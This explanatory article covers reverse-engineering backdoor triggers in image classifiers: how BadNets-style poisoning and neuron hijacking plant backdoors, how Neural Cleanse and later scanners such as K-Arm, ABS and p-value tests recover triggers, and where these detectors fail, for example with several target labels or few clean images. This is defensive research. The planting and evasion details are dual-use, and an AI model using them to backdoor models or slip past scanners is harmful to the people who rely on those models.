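# Reverse-engineering backdoor triggers in image classifiers

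## What is a backdoor trigger, and what does it mean to reverse-engineer one?

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the model receives a particular kind of input. An image classifier gives every picture one label from a fixed list, and a backdoor makes it give a wrong label chosen by the attacker. For example, a traffic-sign classifier might work normally except on signs with a certain sticker, which it labels "speed limit". The sticker is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label. Reverse-engineering the trigger, also called trigger inversion, means using numerical optimization to recover the sticker from the finished model without having seen a picture that carries it.

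The problem exists because many people run classifiers they did not train. Training a large network can take weeks on many processors, so companies hand the job to a cloud provider or download a trained network and adapt it. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) pointed out in *BadNets* that either route lets a malicious party supply a network that passes the user's tests but contains a backdoor.

### Classifiers and gradients

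The classifiers in question are neural networks. A picture enters as an array $x$ of pixel values and passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The individual units of a layer are its neurons, and their output values are activations. The last layer produces one raw score per label, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities:

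$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The label with the highest probability is the network's answer.

Training usually measures error with the cross-entropy loss. For an image whose correct label is $t$, the loss is $-\log p_t$, which is zero if the network puts all its probability on $t$ and grows without limit as $p_t$ approaches zero. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of images.

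The same derivatives exist for the pixels. One can hold the weights fixed, pick any label $t$, and adjust the image step by step to lower $-\log p_t$ until the network outputs $t$. All the searches in this field depend on this method, which is about equally useful for crafting malicious inputs and for finding triggers. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US research programme on backdoors, note that it works for images because the network is differentiable back to its input, which is not true of language models that read discrete tokens.

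### Planting a backdoor

Gu and colleagues used the simplest method, poisoning the training data. The attacker picks a trigger and a target label, stamps the trigger on some of the training images, relabels them with the target label, and trains the network as usual. To fit both the clean and the stamped images, the network has to learn a detector for the trigger somewhere in its weights.

Wang, Yao and colleagues repeated this attack in *Neural Cleanse*, the paper that introduced the inversion method of that name. They used GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs with 43 kinds of sign. Their trigger was a white 4×4-pixel square in the bottom right corner of a 32×32 image. They chose a target label at random, and stamped and relabelled images made up 10 to 20% of the training data across the tasks they tested. The GTSRB network gave the target label to 97.40% of stamped test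 images, a figure known as the attack success rate. Its accuracy on clean test images was 96.51%, compared with 96.83% for the same network trained only on clean data.

A buyer who tests such a network on held-out photographs sees accuracy drop by a third of a percentage point and has no reason to worry, since none of those photographs contains the square. Triggers also work on physical objects. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and their backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

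The white square triggers a universal backdoor, which works on images of every class. A source-specific backdoor works only on images of one or a few classes. Gu and colleagues built source-specific backdoors on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where a single bright pixel in the corner made the network read one chosen digit as another. They trained a network for each of the 90 possible pairs of source and target digits, and in every network the attack failed on at most 0.09% of the triggered images.

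A network trained with a source-specific backdoor may simply learn to associate the patch with the target label, whatever the image's class. Reese and colleagues report that their programme addressed this by also putting the trigger on images of other classes and leaving those labels correct. The network then has to respond to the combination of trigger and class. Defenders have to search many more possibilities for source-specific backdoors, because a classifier with $N$ labels has $N$ possible universal target labels but $N(N-1)$ possible pairs of source and target.

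Several experiments in this literature use models from another attack, neuron hijacking. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) designed it in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* for an attacker who has a trained network but not its training data. The attacker selects an inner neuron and computes a patch that excites it strongly. The attacker then retrains the later layers on images reconstructed from the network, so that the excited neuron makes the network output the target label while clean images keep their usual labels.

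### What the defender has, and what a search should deliver

The defender has the trained network, including its weights, so they can run it on any image and compute gradients. They also have a few clean, correctly labelled images; *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) assumes fewer than 20 per class. The defender does not have the training data or any images containing the trigger. Experiments do not always follow these assumptions. Wang and colleagues, for example, ran their search on the training images, though they report that test images worked about as well.

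Inversion should determine whether the network has a backdoor and, if so, which label is the target. It should also produce a usable copy of the trigger, meaning a change that causes the same behaviour when the defender applies it to new images. Wang and colleagues wanted this copy for repair. A defender can use it to find which neurons the trigger excites, and then either block incoming images that excite them or alter the network until the trigger stops working.

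For each label, most methods search for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign that label to all the clean images. A label that needs a far smaller change than the others is the suspected target of the backdoor. In the GTSRB example, changing sixteen pixels is enough to make the classifier assign the target label to any sign, while an ordinary label would probably require changing many more.

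### Patches that work on networks nobody tampered with

That expectation is weaker than it looks, because untampered classifiers are also easy to fool. The classic demonstration is the adversarial example, an image altered, often too slightly to see, so that the network mislabels it. The alteration is found by computing the gradient with respect to the image's pixels. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from a backdoor because an adversarial change is made for one image and has no effect on others, whereas a trigger works on arbitrary images. This is correct for ordinary adversarial examples, but exceptions were already known when they wrote.

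Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, had looked for a single change $v$ that fools a network on most images at once. Writing $\hat{k}(x)$ for the label that the network gives to image $x$, they required

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{P}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

so that $v$ stays below a size limit $\xi$ and changes the label on at least a share $1-\delta$ of images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current $v$ fails to change an image's label, it computes the smallest additional push that would, adds the push to $v$, and shrinks the result back to the permitted size.

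They tested six standard networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. No pixel value could change by more than 10, compared with a maximum of about 250 in an average image. One fixed perturbation per network changed the predicted label on 77.8% to 93.7% of the 50,000 validation images, depending on the network. Further training on perturbed images helped only a little. A newly computed perturbation still fooled the most vulnerable network 76.2% of the time, down from 93.7%.

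The algorithm is designed to produce a wrong label, but not any particular one. Yet when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues mapped the errors of one network, GoogLeNet, they found that images from most classes were mislabeled with one of a handful of "dominant labels". They suspect that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images. Whatever the cause, this is awkward for anyone looking for backdoors, because a network in which one small change moves many classes to the same label behaves much like a network with a universal backdoor.

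A universal perturbation touches every pixel slightly, which at least makes it look different from a sticker. The adversarial patch removes that difference. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, replaced part of the image outright and trained the patch $p$ to make a chosen label $\hat{y}$ as probable as possible, averaged over many images $x$, locations $l$ and transformations $t$ such as rotation and scaling:

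$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

Here $A$ is the operation that pastes the transformed patch onto the image. The researchers printed a patch aimed at the label "toaster" and laid it on a table beside a banana. A standard ImageNet network labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence before the patch was added and "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards. A photograph of a real toaster, pasted in as a control, worked far less well than the patch.

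This procedure is very close to trigger inversion. Both take clean images and a chosen label and run gradient descent on the contents of a patch. The main difference is that Brown and colleagues fixed the patch's size and increased its success rate, while trigger inversion requires a high success rate and shrinks the patch. Finding a patch that sends every image to one label is therefore not evidence of tampering, since such patches exist for clean networks too. Any evidence has to come from how small the patch is compared with those for other labels, and even a small patch isn't conclusive, because some clean networks have labels with unusually small "natural triggers".

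Gu and colleagues called adversarial inputs "bugs in non-malicious models", unlike backdoors, which somebody plants. The distinction is sound, but it depends on the network's history, which a defender who has only the weights cannot check. Reese and colleagues concede that a strong response to a patch could come from a backdoor or an accidental weakness. They tried to make their test models resistant to adversarial inputs and as accurate as possible, to widen the gap between planted and accidental weaknesses, but false alarms remained a major problem throughout their programme.

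### The datasets and the TrojAI competition

The number of labels largely determines how hard a network is to scan. The last column of the table gives the number of source-and-target pairs that an exhaustive search for source-specific backdoors would have to try.

| Dataset | Images | Labels | Ordered label pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 | 90 |
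| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 1,806 |
| PubFig | faces of public figures | 65 | 4,160 |
| ImageNet | photographs of objects and animals | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| YouTube Face | faces from YouTube videos | 1,283 | 1,644,806 |
| VGG-Face | faces | 2,622 | 6,872,262 |

Researchers who plant their own backdoors in such networks also know what they are looking for, so they can easily tune a method to find it. TrojAI, the programme that Reese and colleagues report on, made such tuning harder by testing each method on models its developers had never seen. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the programme in 2020 to develop ways of detecting backdoors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. In each round of the competition, NIST released a set of training models with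 the answers and withheld a set of test models. Teams submitted a scanner, a program that checks whether a trained model has a backdoor, and NIST ran it on the test models using machines cut off from the internet.

In the second round, for example, the 1,104 training models classified invented traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, according to NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* (2020). Each model had 5 to 25 classes, with 10 to 20 clean example images per class. Half of the models had a backdoor, which attacked one class, two classes or all of them. The trigger was either a coloured polygon on the sign or a photo filter applied to the whole image.

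Shen and colleagues report that the first four rounds had 100, 144, 288 and 288 hidden models, with time limits of 24, 24, 48 and 48 hours. This left only ten minutes per model from the second round on.

A scanner had to return a probability $q$ that the model was backdoored. At first NIST ranked the scanners by cross-entropy, the same loss as in training: $-\log q$ for a backdoored model and $-\log(1-q)$ for a clean one, averaged over all test models. A scanner that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (TrojAI, 2020) gave the pass mark for the first round as 0.3465, half of that score. The organizers then tested the passing scanners on another set of withheld models to check whether they had been tuned to the test set.

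Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and Reese and colleagues recall that teams whose detectors were already fairly accurate spent much effort calibrating their probabilities, or simply clipped them away from 0 and 1. The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model receives a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect ranking earns 1. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a scanner can do well on it and still leave its user to decide how high a score should raise an alarm.

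## How does Neural Cleanse search for a trigger?

Neural Cleanse measures the size of a change by how much of the image it replaces. The argument for comparing labels by this size is based on what Wang and colleagues call shortcuts.

### The shortcut argument

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one per label. Making the network label a stop sign "speed limit" normally requires changing the picture enough to move it across the boundary between two regions. A single change that does this for every kind of sign has to outweigh the features of all of them. A backdoor adds a shortcut, which Wang and colleagues describe as an extra dimension. Any image containing the trigger has a high value along that dimension and falls in the target label's region, whatever its original label.

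Let $|T_t|$ be the size of a trigger planted for label $t$, and let $\delta_{\forall\to t}$ be the size of the smallest change that sends every image to $t$. The argument is then

$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \;\le\; |T_t| \;\ll\; \min_{i\neq t}\, \delta_{\forall\to i}.$$

The left-hand inequality follows from the definitions, because the trigger is itself a change that sends every image to $t$, so the smallest such change can't be larger than the trigger. The inequality is only approximate for real triggers, which fail on a few images. The GTSRB trigger worked on 97.40% of test images, but the search requires 99%, so the smallest change that meets the requirement could be slightly larger than the planted square. A gradient search may also fail to find the smallest change.

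The right-hand inequality is an empirical claim about attackers and networks. Attackers probably want small triggers because people notice large ones, but a backdoor trigger doesn't have to be small by definition. Clean labels aren't guaranteed to need large changes either. Wang and colleagues also assume that most labels are clean, since otherwise there would be no normal size to compare with.

### The mask, the pattern and the loss

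The search describes a trigger with two arrays. The pattern $\Delta$ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern's colour replaces the original. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and for each colour channel $c$, the stamped image $x'$ is

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}.$$

The original pixel stays unchanged where the mask is 0, and the pattern replaces it where the mask is 1. A 32×32 colour image has 1,024 mask values and 3,072 pattern values, so the search adjusts 4,096 numbers.

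For a label $y_t$, Neural Cleanse looks for the mask and pattern that minimize

$$\ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over a set of clean images $x$. Here $f$ is the network and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss. The second term is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of all its values, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The first term alone would accept a trigger that covers the whole picture, and the second alone would accept an empty mask.

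Neural Cleanse uses a continuous mask so that the search can raise a pixel's mask value slightly and see whether the loss falls. A mask restricted to zeros and ones has no gradient to follow, and there are too many such masks, $2^{1024}$, to try them all. A continuous mask can still represent an ordinary sticker, which either covers a pixel or doesn't, by having every value at 0 or 1.

For such a sticker, the L1 norm is the number of pixels covered. Counting the non-zero pixels would give the same answer, but the count doesn't change when a mask value moves from 0.6 to 0.5, so it has no useful gradient either. The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, has a gradient but is smaller for faint, spread-out masks. Sixteen pixels at full strength have an L2 norm of 4, while 64 pixels at quarter strength have an L2 norm of 2. Both have an L1 norm of 16, so making the trigger fainter and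 more spread out in this way doesn't reduce the L1 penalty.

Neural Cleanse doesn't penalize the pattern, so the search can choose any colours. Wang and colleagues tested this with squares of randomly coloured pixels and detected the backdoor in all four networks they tried.

### The search for one label, and then for all of them

The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the network and the label. If it is too low, the trigger stays large, and if it is too high, the trigger stops working. Wang and colleagues write only that they adjusted it during the search to keep the success rate above 99%. The schedule is in their published code, Wang's *visualizer.py* (2018). For one label it runs as follows:

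1. Begin with a starting mask and pattern, and set $\lambda$ to 0, so that only the success of the trigger counts.
2. Stamp the current trigger on a batch of 32 clean images, compute the loss, and adjust the mask and pattern with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. A fixed number of batches makes up one step.
3. At the end of each step, compute the share of stamped images that received the label. If it is at least 99% and the mask is smaller than any earlier one that did as well, save the mask and pattern.
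4. After ten successive steps at 99% or more, give $\lambda$ a small positive starting value.
5. From then on, multiply $\lambda$ by 1.5 after every ten successive steps at or above 99%, and divide it by $1.5^{1.5}$, about 1.84, after every ten successive steps below.
6. Stop once $\lambda$ has gone both up and down and the smallest saved mask has gone 20 steps without shrinking by more than 1% in any of them. Otherwise stop at a fixed maximum number of steps.

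The search therefore first finds any trigger that works, however large, and then shrinks it. Because $\lambda$ falls faster than it rises, a trigger that has shrunk too far quickly starts working again. The code returns the smallest successful mask it has saved, even if the last few steps produced worse ones. If no mask reached 99% success, it returns the final one.

The code also keeps mask values between 0 and 1. Adam adjusts an unrestricted number $\theta$ for each pixel, and the code computes the mask value as $\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(\theta)+\tfrac{1}{2}$, which stays within that range for any $\theta$. It computes colour values the same way, scaled to run from 0 to 255.

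Neural Cleanse then repeats the procedure for every other label, producing $N$ candidate triggers for a network with $N$ labels. It uses an outlier test on the triggers' sizes, called the anomaly index, to check whether one is suspiciously small. The running time grows in proportion to $N$, so later methods try to abandon unpromising labels early.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a network for 32×32 images has a backdoor with the target label "airplane", triggered by a 16-pixel patch, and that a 90-pixel pattern resembling a wing also makes the network output "airplane" because airplanes have wings. Let $\lambda = 0.01$ and, to keep the arithmetic short, assume that each candidate produces the same probability of "airplane" on every image.

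| Candidate | Size of mask | Probability of "airplane" | Cross-entropy | $\lambda$ × size | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty mask | 0 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.00 | 3.91 |
| Planted patch | 16 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Wing pattern | 90 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The patch has the lowest total loss, although the wing is slightly better at producing the label. A clean label such as "deer" has no planted patch, so its best candidate might be another natural pattern of about 90 pixels. If every search finds its best candidate, the trigger for "airplane" has 16 pixels and the triggers for the other labels have about 90.

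The search starts with $\lambda = 0$, where the wing has a lower loss than the patch (0.01 against 0.02), so the loss does not yet favour the smaller trigger. When $\lambda$ is above about 0.043, the wing has a higher loss than an empty mask, and above about 0.24 the patch does too. The search would then shrink the mask until the trigger failed, and the schedule would lower $\lambda$ again.

### Six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts

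Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored networks. They trained four themselves on data poisoned with white squares, like the GTSRB one, that covered roughly 1% of the image. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, were face-recognition networks from the inventors of neuron hijacking. Trojan Square's trigger was a square and Trojan Watermark's was a watermark made of text and a symbol, each covering about 7% of the image. All six backdoors worked on at least 97% of triggered images.

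For comparison, the researchers trained a clean version of each of their four networks with the same settings. The two Trojan networks share one clean original, so there were five clean networks in total.

| Network | Labels | Layers | Pixels in planted trigger | Size of recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 4 | 16 | 12.0 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 8 | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 8 | 25 | 22.8 |
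| PubFig | 65 | 16 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 16 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 16 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In every row, the recovered trigger is smaller than the planted one. The upper bound therefore held in practice, even though the search is approximate and requires a higher success rate than some of the planted triggers achieve. For the two Trojan networks, the recovered trigger is far smaller than the attacker's and in a different place.

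The gap in trigger size between the target label and the clean labels, which doesn't follow from definitions alone, also appeared in all six networks. The target label's trigger was far below the median size and clearly smaller than the smallest trigger for any clean label. Wang and colleagues state in their conference slides that the infected label always had the smallest L1 norm. The anomaly index separated all six networks from their clean counterparts.

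This is a good result for a first method, but the test covered only six backdoors, the four built for it all used the same simple white square, and the networks were modest in size. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) reports a retest on four larger architectures, VGG19, ResNet101, Inceptionv4 and ResNeXt152, each trained on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The trigger was deliberately small and simple, so the method should have found it. Neural Cleanse classified both the clean and the backdoored network correctly in only one of the eight combinations, VGG19 on CIFAR-10. In two others it flagged both networks, and in the remaining five it flagged neither. The recovered triggers also looked less like the planted one in more complex networks.

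### A wing instead of the trigger

One reason for such failures is that the search can settle on the wrong pattern. In *ABS*, which introduced a competing scanner called artificial brain stimulation, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) planted a backdoor in a VGG19 network trained on CIFAR-10, with a yellow rectangle as the trigger and "airplane" as the target label. When they ran Neural Cleanse on that label, about 60% of runs produced a pattern close to the rectangle, and the other 40% produced something that looked like a wing. The runs differed only in the random seed that set the starting point.

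Both patterns are local optima, meaning that any small adjustment to either makes the loss worse. In the invented example above, a mask halfway between the two would have the patch and the wing both at half strength. Its size is 53, which adds 0.53 to the loss. If neither half-strength pattern has much effect and the probability of "airplane" is only 0.1, the cross-entropy is 2.30 and the total loss is 2.83. A search that has reached the wing, where the loss is 0.91, would have to pass through a mask like this one to get to the patch, where the loss is 0.18. Gradient descent stays at the wing instead, because it moves in the direction that lowers the loss.

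*Universal Soldier* (2023) suggests why the search often finds the trigger anyway. In a backdoored network, both the target class's own features and the trigger's features lead to the target label, and the optimization has to end up with one set or the other. In a simple test without the limit on mask size, the search tended to return class features for the clean labels and the trigger for the backdoored one. A trigger is easy to learn, so the network responds to it strongly. However, the paper warns that on GTSRB and larger datasets, some class features may be strong enough to yield changes about as small as the trigger.

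A run that ends at the wing gives the defender a misleading picture and can also hide the backdoor. If the wing is about as large as the patterns for clean labels, "airplane" no longer stands out and the scanner passes the network. The defender can reduce this risk by running the search several times and keeping the smallest result. If each run has a 40% chance of missing the trigger, five independent runs would all miss it only about 1% of the time. But this takes five times as long, and the clean labels need the same number of runs for a fair comparison, so their patterns may shrink too.

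*Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a Neural Cleanse trigger from another network, for CIFAR-10, that also resembles an actual airplane. In that case, the method could find a highly successful trigger for any class, backdoored or not.

### Too few clean images

Liu and colleagues also found that Neural Cleanse detects fewer backdoors when the defender has fewer clean images. They tested it on CIFAR-10 networks with triggers covering about 6% of the image, averaging over five runs because the results depend on the seed. It detected about 67% of the backdoors with all 50,000 training images and about 20% with ten images, one per label.

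Detection fell most for the two ResNet architectures, from 73% to 7%, and fell from 60% to 27% for VGG. The 67% at the top of the range is partly a result of the trigger size, since 6% is near the limit of what Neural Cleanse can find on this dataset. Liu and colleagues had an interest in showing the limits of a rival method, but they also tested it on the GTSRB network that Wang and colleagues had released. On that network, Neural Cleanse found the backdoor every time with the full training set and never with one image per label, so large triggers don't fully explain the drop.

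Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the clean labels' triggers becoming smaller. Each clean image constrains the search, because the trigger has to work on it. With thousands of images, a trigger for "deer" has to work on airplanes, trucks and frogs of almost every appearance. With only ten, a small change can exploit accidental details of those images, much as an ordinary adversarial example does with a single image. The clean labels' triggers therefore shrink, and the size gap that the method depends on disappears. The 99% success rate also becomes uninformative about images outside the ten.

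Wang and colleagues had also tested smaller samples, though not nearly as small. They repeated their experiment with half of the test images and again separated all the backdoored networks from the clean ones. That left 325 images for PubFig, or five per person, and 5,000 for the Trojan networks, or fewer than two for each of 2,622 people. The search for any one label uses images from all classes, so the total number of images probably matters more than the number per class. This result is therefore compatible with the failure at one image per label, where the total was only ten.

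*CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a more recent scanner, seems to need a similar number of images. It applies trigger inversion to classifiers built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and uses 1,000 unlabelled images. With 500, the success rate of the recovered triggers fell by 5 to 10%, and with 100 it fell by 50 to 60%. Using more than 1,000 did not raise it significantly. Neural Cleanse uses a different method and different networks, so its threshold may not be exactly the same.

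Liu and colleagues also tried to improve Neural Cleanse by changing its settings while keeping one image per label. Lowering the required success rate from 99% to 90% or 80% made little difference to detection. Setting the multiplier for $\lambda$ to 1, which in effect switches the schedule off, raised detection on VGG from 27% to 60%, but the share of clean networks it correctly passed fell from 100% to 72%. They then enlarged the sample with data augmentation, which adds slightly altered copies of the images. On ResNet this raised detection from 7% to 33% but lowered the share of clean networks correctly passed from 85% to 50%. They suspect that altered copies of the same ten pictures add too little variety to guide the search.

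## How do recovered triggers become a verdict?

Trigger inversion returns a trigger for every label, whether or not the network has a backdoor, so a scanner needs a rule for deciding when one is suspiciously small. Neural Cleanse uses only the trigger sizes from the network under test, so the defender doesn't need a second network for reference.

### The anomaly index

Call the trigger sizes $s_1, \dots, s_N$ and their median $M$. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median distance of the sizes from $M$, and the anomaly index of label $i$ is its own distance divided by a multiple of the MAD:

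$$\text{MAD} = \operatorname{median}_i |s_i - M|, \qquad a_i = \frac{|s_i - M|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The constant 1.4826 converts the MAD into a standard deviation. Half the values of a normal distribution lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD of normal data is 0.6745 standard deviations, and the constant is 1/0.6745. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. They ignore unusually large triggers because these only show that a label is hard to reach.

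Suppose a network with ten labels gives these sizes (the numbers are invented):

| Size | 14 | 71 | 78 | 83 | 88 | 90 | 94 | 99 | 105 | 112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from median | 75 | 18 | 11 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 16 | 23 |

The median is 89 and the MAD is 10.5. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives 15.6. The smallest trigger is 75 below the median, so its index is 75/15.6, or about 4.8. The next smallest has an index of 1.2. The rule would flag any trigger smaller than about 58.

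The mean and standard deviation would work less well, because the outlier affects both. Here they are 83.4 and 27.3, so the smallest trigger is only 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. The median and the MAD would be the same whether that trigger had 1 pixel or 60.

The index also has a maximum, since a trigger can't be smaller than zero. In this example it is 89/15.6, or 5.7. If the clean labels vary so much that the MAD is more than about a third of the median, no label can reach 2, even with an empty trigger.

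### Many labels, many false alarms

The highest index was above 3 in all six of Wang and colleagues' backdoored networks and below 2 in every clean counterpart. The rule was less accurate about individual labels. It flagged the target label and 23 clean ones in the backdoored YouTube Face network, and one clean label in Trojan Square. Wang and colleagues consider this harmless because retraining the network to resist the triggers for those labels lowered its accuracy by less than 1%. That is reasonable if the defender has already decided to repair the network, but it doesn't help a defender who wants to know whether somebody tampered with it.

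They also write that a label with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. The figure comes from the normal distribution, where about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. It describes how often the rule does not flag a clean label. The probability that a flagged label is a real target is different because it depends on how many clean labels the scanner tests. In YouTube Face, one of the 24 flagged labels, or about 4%, was the target.

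Statisticians call this the multiple-comparison problem. If the sizes of triggers recovered for clean labels were normally distributed, about 2.3% would lie more than two standard deviations below the median. The table shows what this implies for networks without a backdoor, assuming the labels are independent and the scanner estimates the median and spread exactly.

| Labels | Expected false flags | Chance of at least one | Threshold that would cut this chance to 5% |
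|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 21% | 2.6 |
| 43 | 1.0 | 63% | 3.0 |
| 1,283 | 29 | nearly 100% | 3.9 |

Raising the threshold to correct for the 1,283 labels in YouTube Face would have removed the false alarms but narrowly missed the backdoor. The target label had an index of 3.91, and the corrected threshold is 3.94 before rounding.

The predicted 29 false flags are close to the observed 23, but this doesn't prove that chance explains them. Trigger sizes are not normally distributed, since they can't be negative and, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, their distribution is asymmetric. The calculation also predicts 29 false flags for the clean YouTube Face network, where no label reached 2.

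More recent tests show that the normal distribution can predict too many false alarms or too few. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, trained ten clean networks per dataset and ran Neural Cleanse five times on each. It passed 72% of the runs on CIFAR-10, where the normal distribution predicts 79%, and 62% on GTSRB, where the prediction is 37%. On 40 classes of TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it passed 10%, where the prediction is 40%. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on more than the number of labels, and a threshold of 2 doesn't guarantee any particular rate.

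### Several target labels

The index also works only if most labels are clean. Suppose an attacker plants four backdoors in the ten-label network, each with its own target label, and the recovered trigger sizes become 14, 15, 16, 18, 83, 88, 94, 99, 105 and 112. The median barely changes, at 85.5, but the MAD rises to 23 because four of the distances from the median are now around 70. The smallest trigger's index drops from 4.8 to 2.1, and the trigger of size 18 falls just below the threshold. If a fifth backdoor reduces the 83 to 17, the median falls between the two groups and the smallest trigger's index drops to 0.7.

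Wang and colleagues found the same effect in real networks. Detection became very difficult on GTSRB once more than 8 of the 43 labels were targets. It worked with up to 3 of 10 labels as targets on MNIST, 24 of 65 on PubFig and 375 of 1,283 on YouTube Face. The search still recovered the correct trigger for every target label, and all of these triggers were smaller than those of the clean labels. A person would probably notice the two groups in a list of the sizes, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender inspect the triggers by eye.

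An attacker can exploit this weakness fairly easily on most of these datasets. The MNIST, GTSRB and PubFig networks could learn a separate trigger for every label without losing accuracy. On YouTube Face, however, the average attack success rate dropped noticeably once more than 15.6% of the labels were targets, well before the backdoors became undetectable.

### Two labels

The index is useless when there are only two labels. If the trigger sizes are $a$ and $b$, with $a < b$, the median is halfway between them. Both sizes are then $(b-a)/2$ from the median, which is also the MAD, so each label's index is 1/1.4826, or 0.67, whatever the sizes. A network with triggers of 14 and 90 pixels gets the same score as one with triggers of 89 and 90. The method therefore can't be used on many practical classifiers, such as those that decide whether a scan shows a disease.

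### Fixed thresholds

A scanner can avoid comparing labels by setting a maximum size in advance. K-Arm, the scanner of Shen and colleagues, flags a network if its smallest trigger has a size below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\min_i s_i < \tau$$

$\tau$ was 300 for the TrojAI networks and 350 for ImageNet. This rule works with two labels, and having several target labels doesn't weaken it. It also suits K-Arm, which doesn't finish the search for every label and so lacks a full set of trigger sizes to compare.

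Choosing $\tau$ is difficult. Shen and colleagues tried five values between 100 and 500 on 40 TrojAI networks, knowing which half were backdoored. A defender with a single downloaded network can't do this. A threshold also doesn't carry over easily from one kind of image to another. In *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) found that triggers for both clean and target labels were generally larger on 96×96 images than on 32×32 ones, so no single threshold suited both sizes.

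A defender who has a clean network for the same task could simply use it instead of calibrating with it, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CSO-LLM*, a paper on language models used as classifiers. This objection is weaker in TrojAI, where the calibration networks classify different sets of signs from the network under test.

Other scanners set a threshold on the trigger's success rate. Artificial brain stimulation, for example, limits the trigger's size and scores how often it works. UNICORN, a scanner for many kinds of trigger, flags a network if any recovered trigger succeeds on more than 90% of images. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it classified only 52% of clean runs as clean on CIFAR-10 and 46% on GTSRB. BTI-DBF, another recent method, always outputs a target label, so Yang and colleagues had to add a threshold before it could classify any network as clean.

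### A p-value for the smallest trigger

The multiple-comparison problem has a standard solution, which is to ask how small the smallest of many clean triggers would normally be. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, built a test on this idea. They search for a small change added to the pixels, and do so separately for each ordered pair of source and target labels, which gives $K(K-1)$ sizes for $K$ labels. They then take the reciprocal $r$ of each size, so that suspiciously small changes become large values. If $G(r)$ is the probability that a clean pair's reciprocal is at most $r$, the p-value is

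$$p = 1 - G(r_{\max})^{K(K-1)}.$$

The power is the probability that all the reciprocals would be at most $r_{\max}$ if every pair were clean and independent. With ten labels there are 90 pairs, so $p$ falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if a single clean pair's reciprocal would exceed $r_{\max}$ less than 0.06% of the time. The test therefore becomes stricter as labels are added.

A single target label can be involved in up to $K-1$ pairs, so the researchers estimate $G$ by leaving out the $K-1$ largest reciprocals and fitting a Gamma distribution, which has a long right tail, to the rest. Some of the excluded values may be clean, so fitting the remaining values as a complete sample would make clean values look less spread out than they are. The fit therefore treats the remaining values as a sample cut off at the smallest excluded value.

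This method was tested on 100 CIFAR-10 networks: 25 clean ones, two groups of 25 with source-specific backdoors, and 25 with universal backdoors. All the triggers were nearly invisible. The basic version detected 92% of the backdoors in each source-specific group and all the universal ones, with no false alarms. Fitting the distribution to all 90 reciprocals lowered detection to between 44% and 52%, because the backdoored pairs made large values look normal. Neural Cleanse also detected all the universal backdoors, but with its default settings it raised false alarms on 16% of the clean networks and found at most 36% of the source-specific backdoors, mostly because it searches for one change that works on every class.

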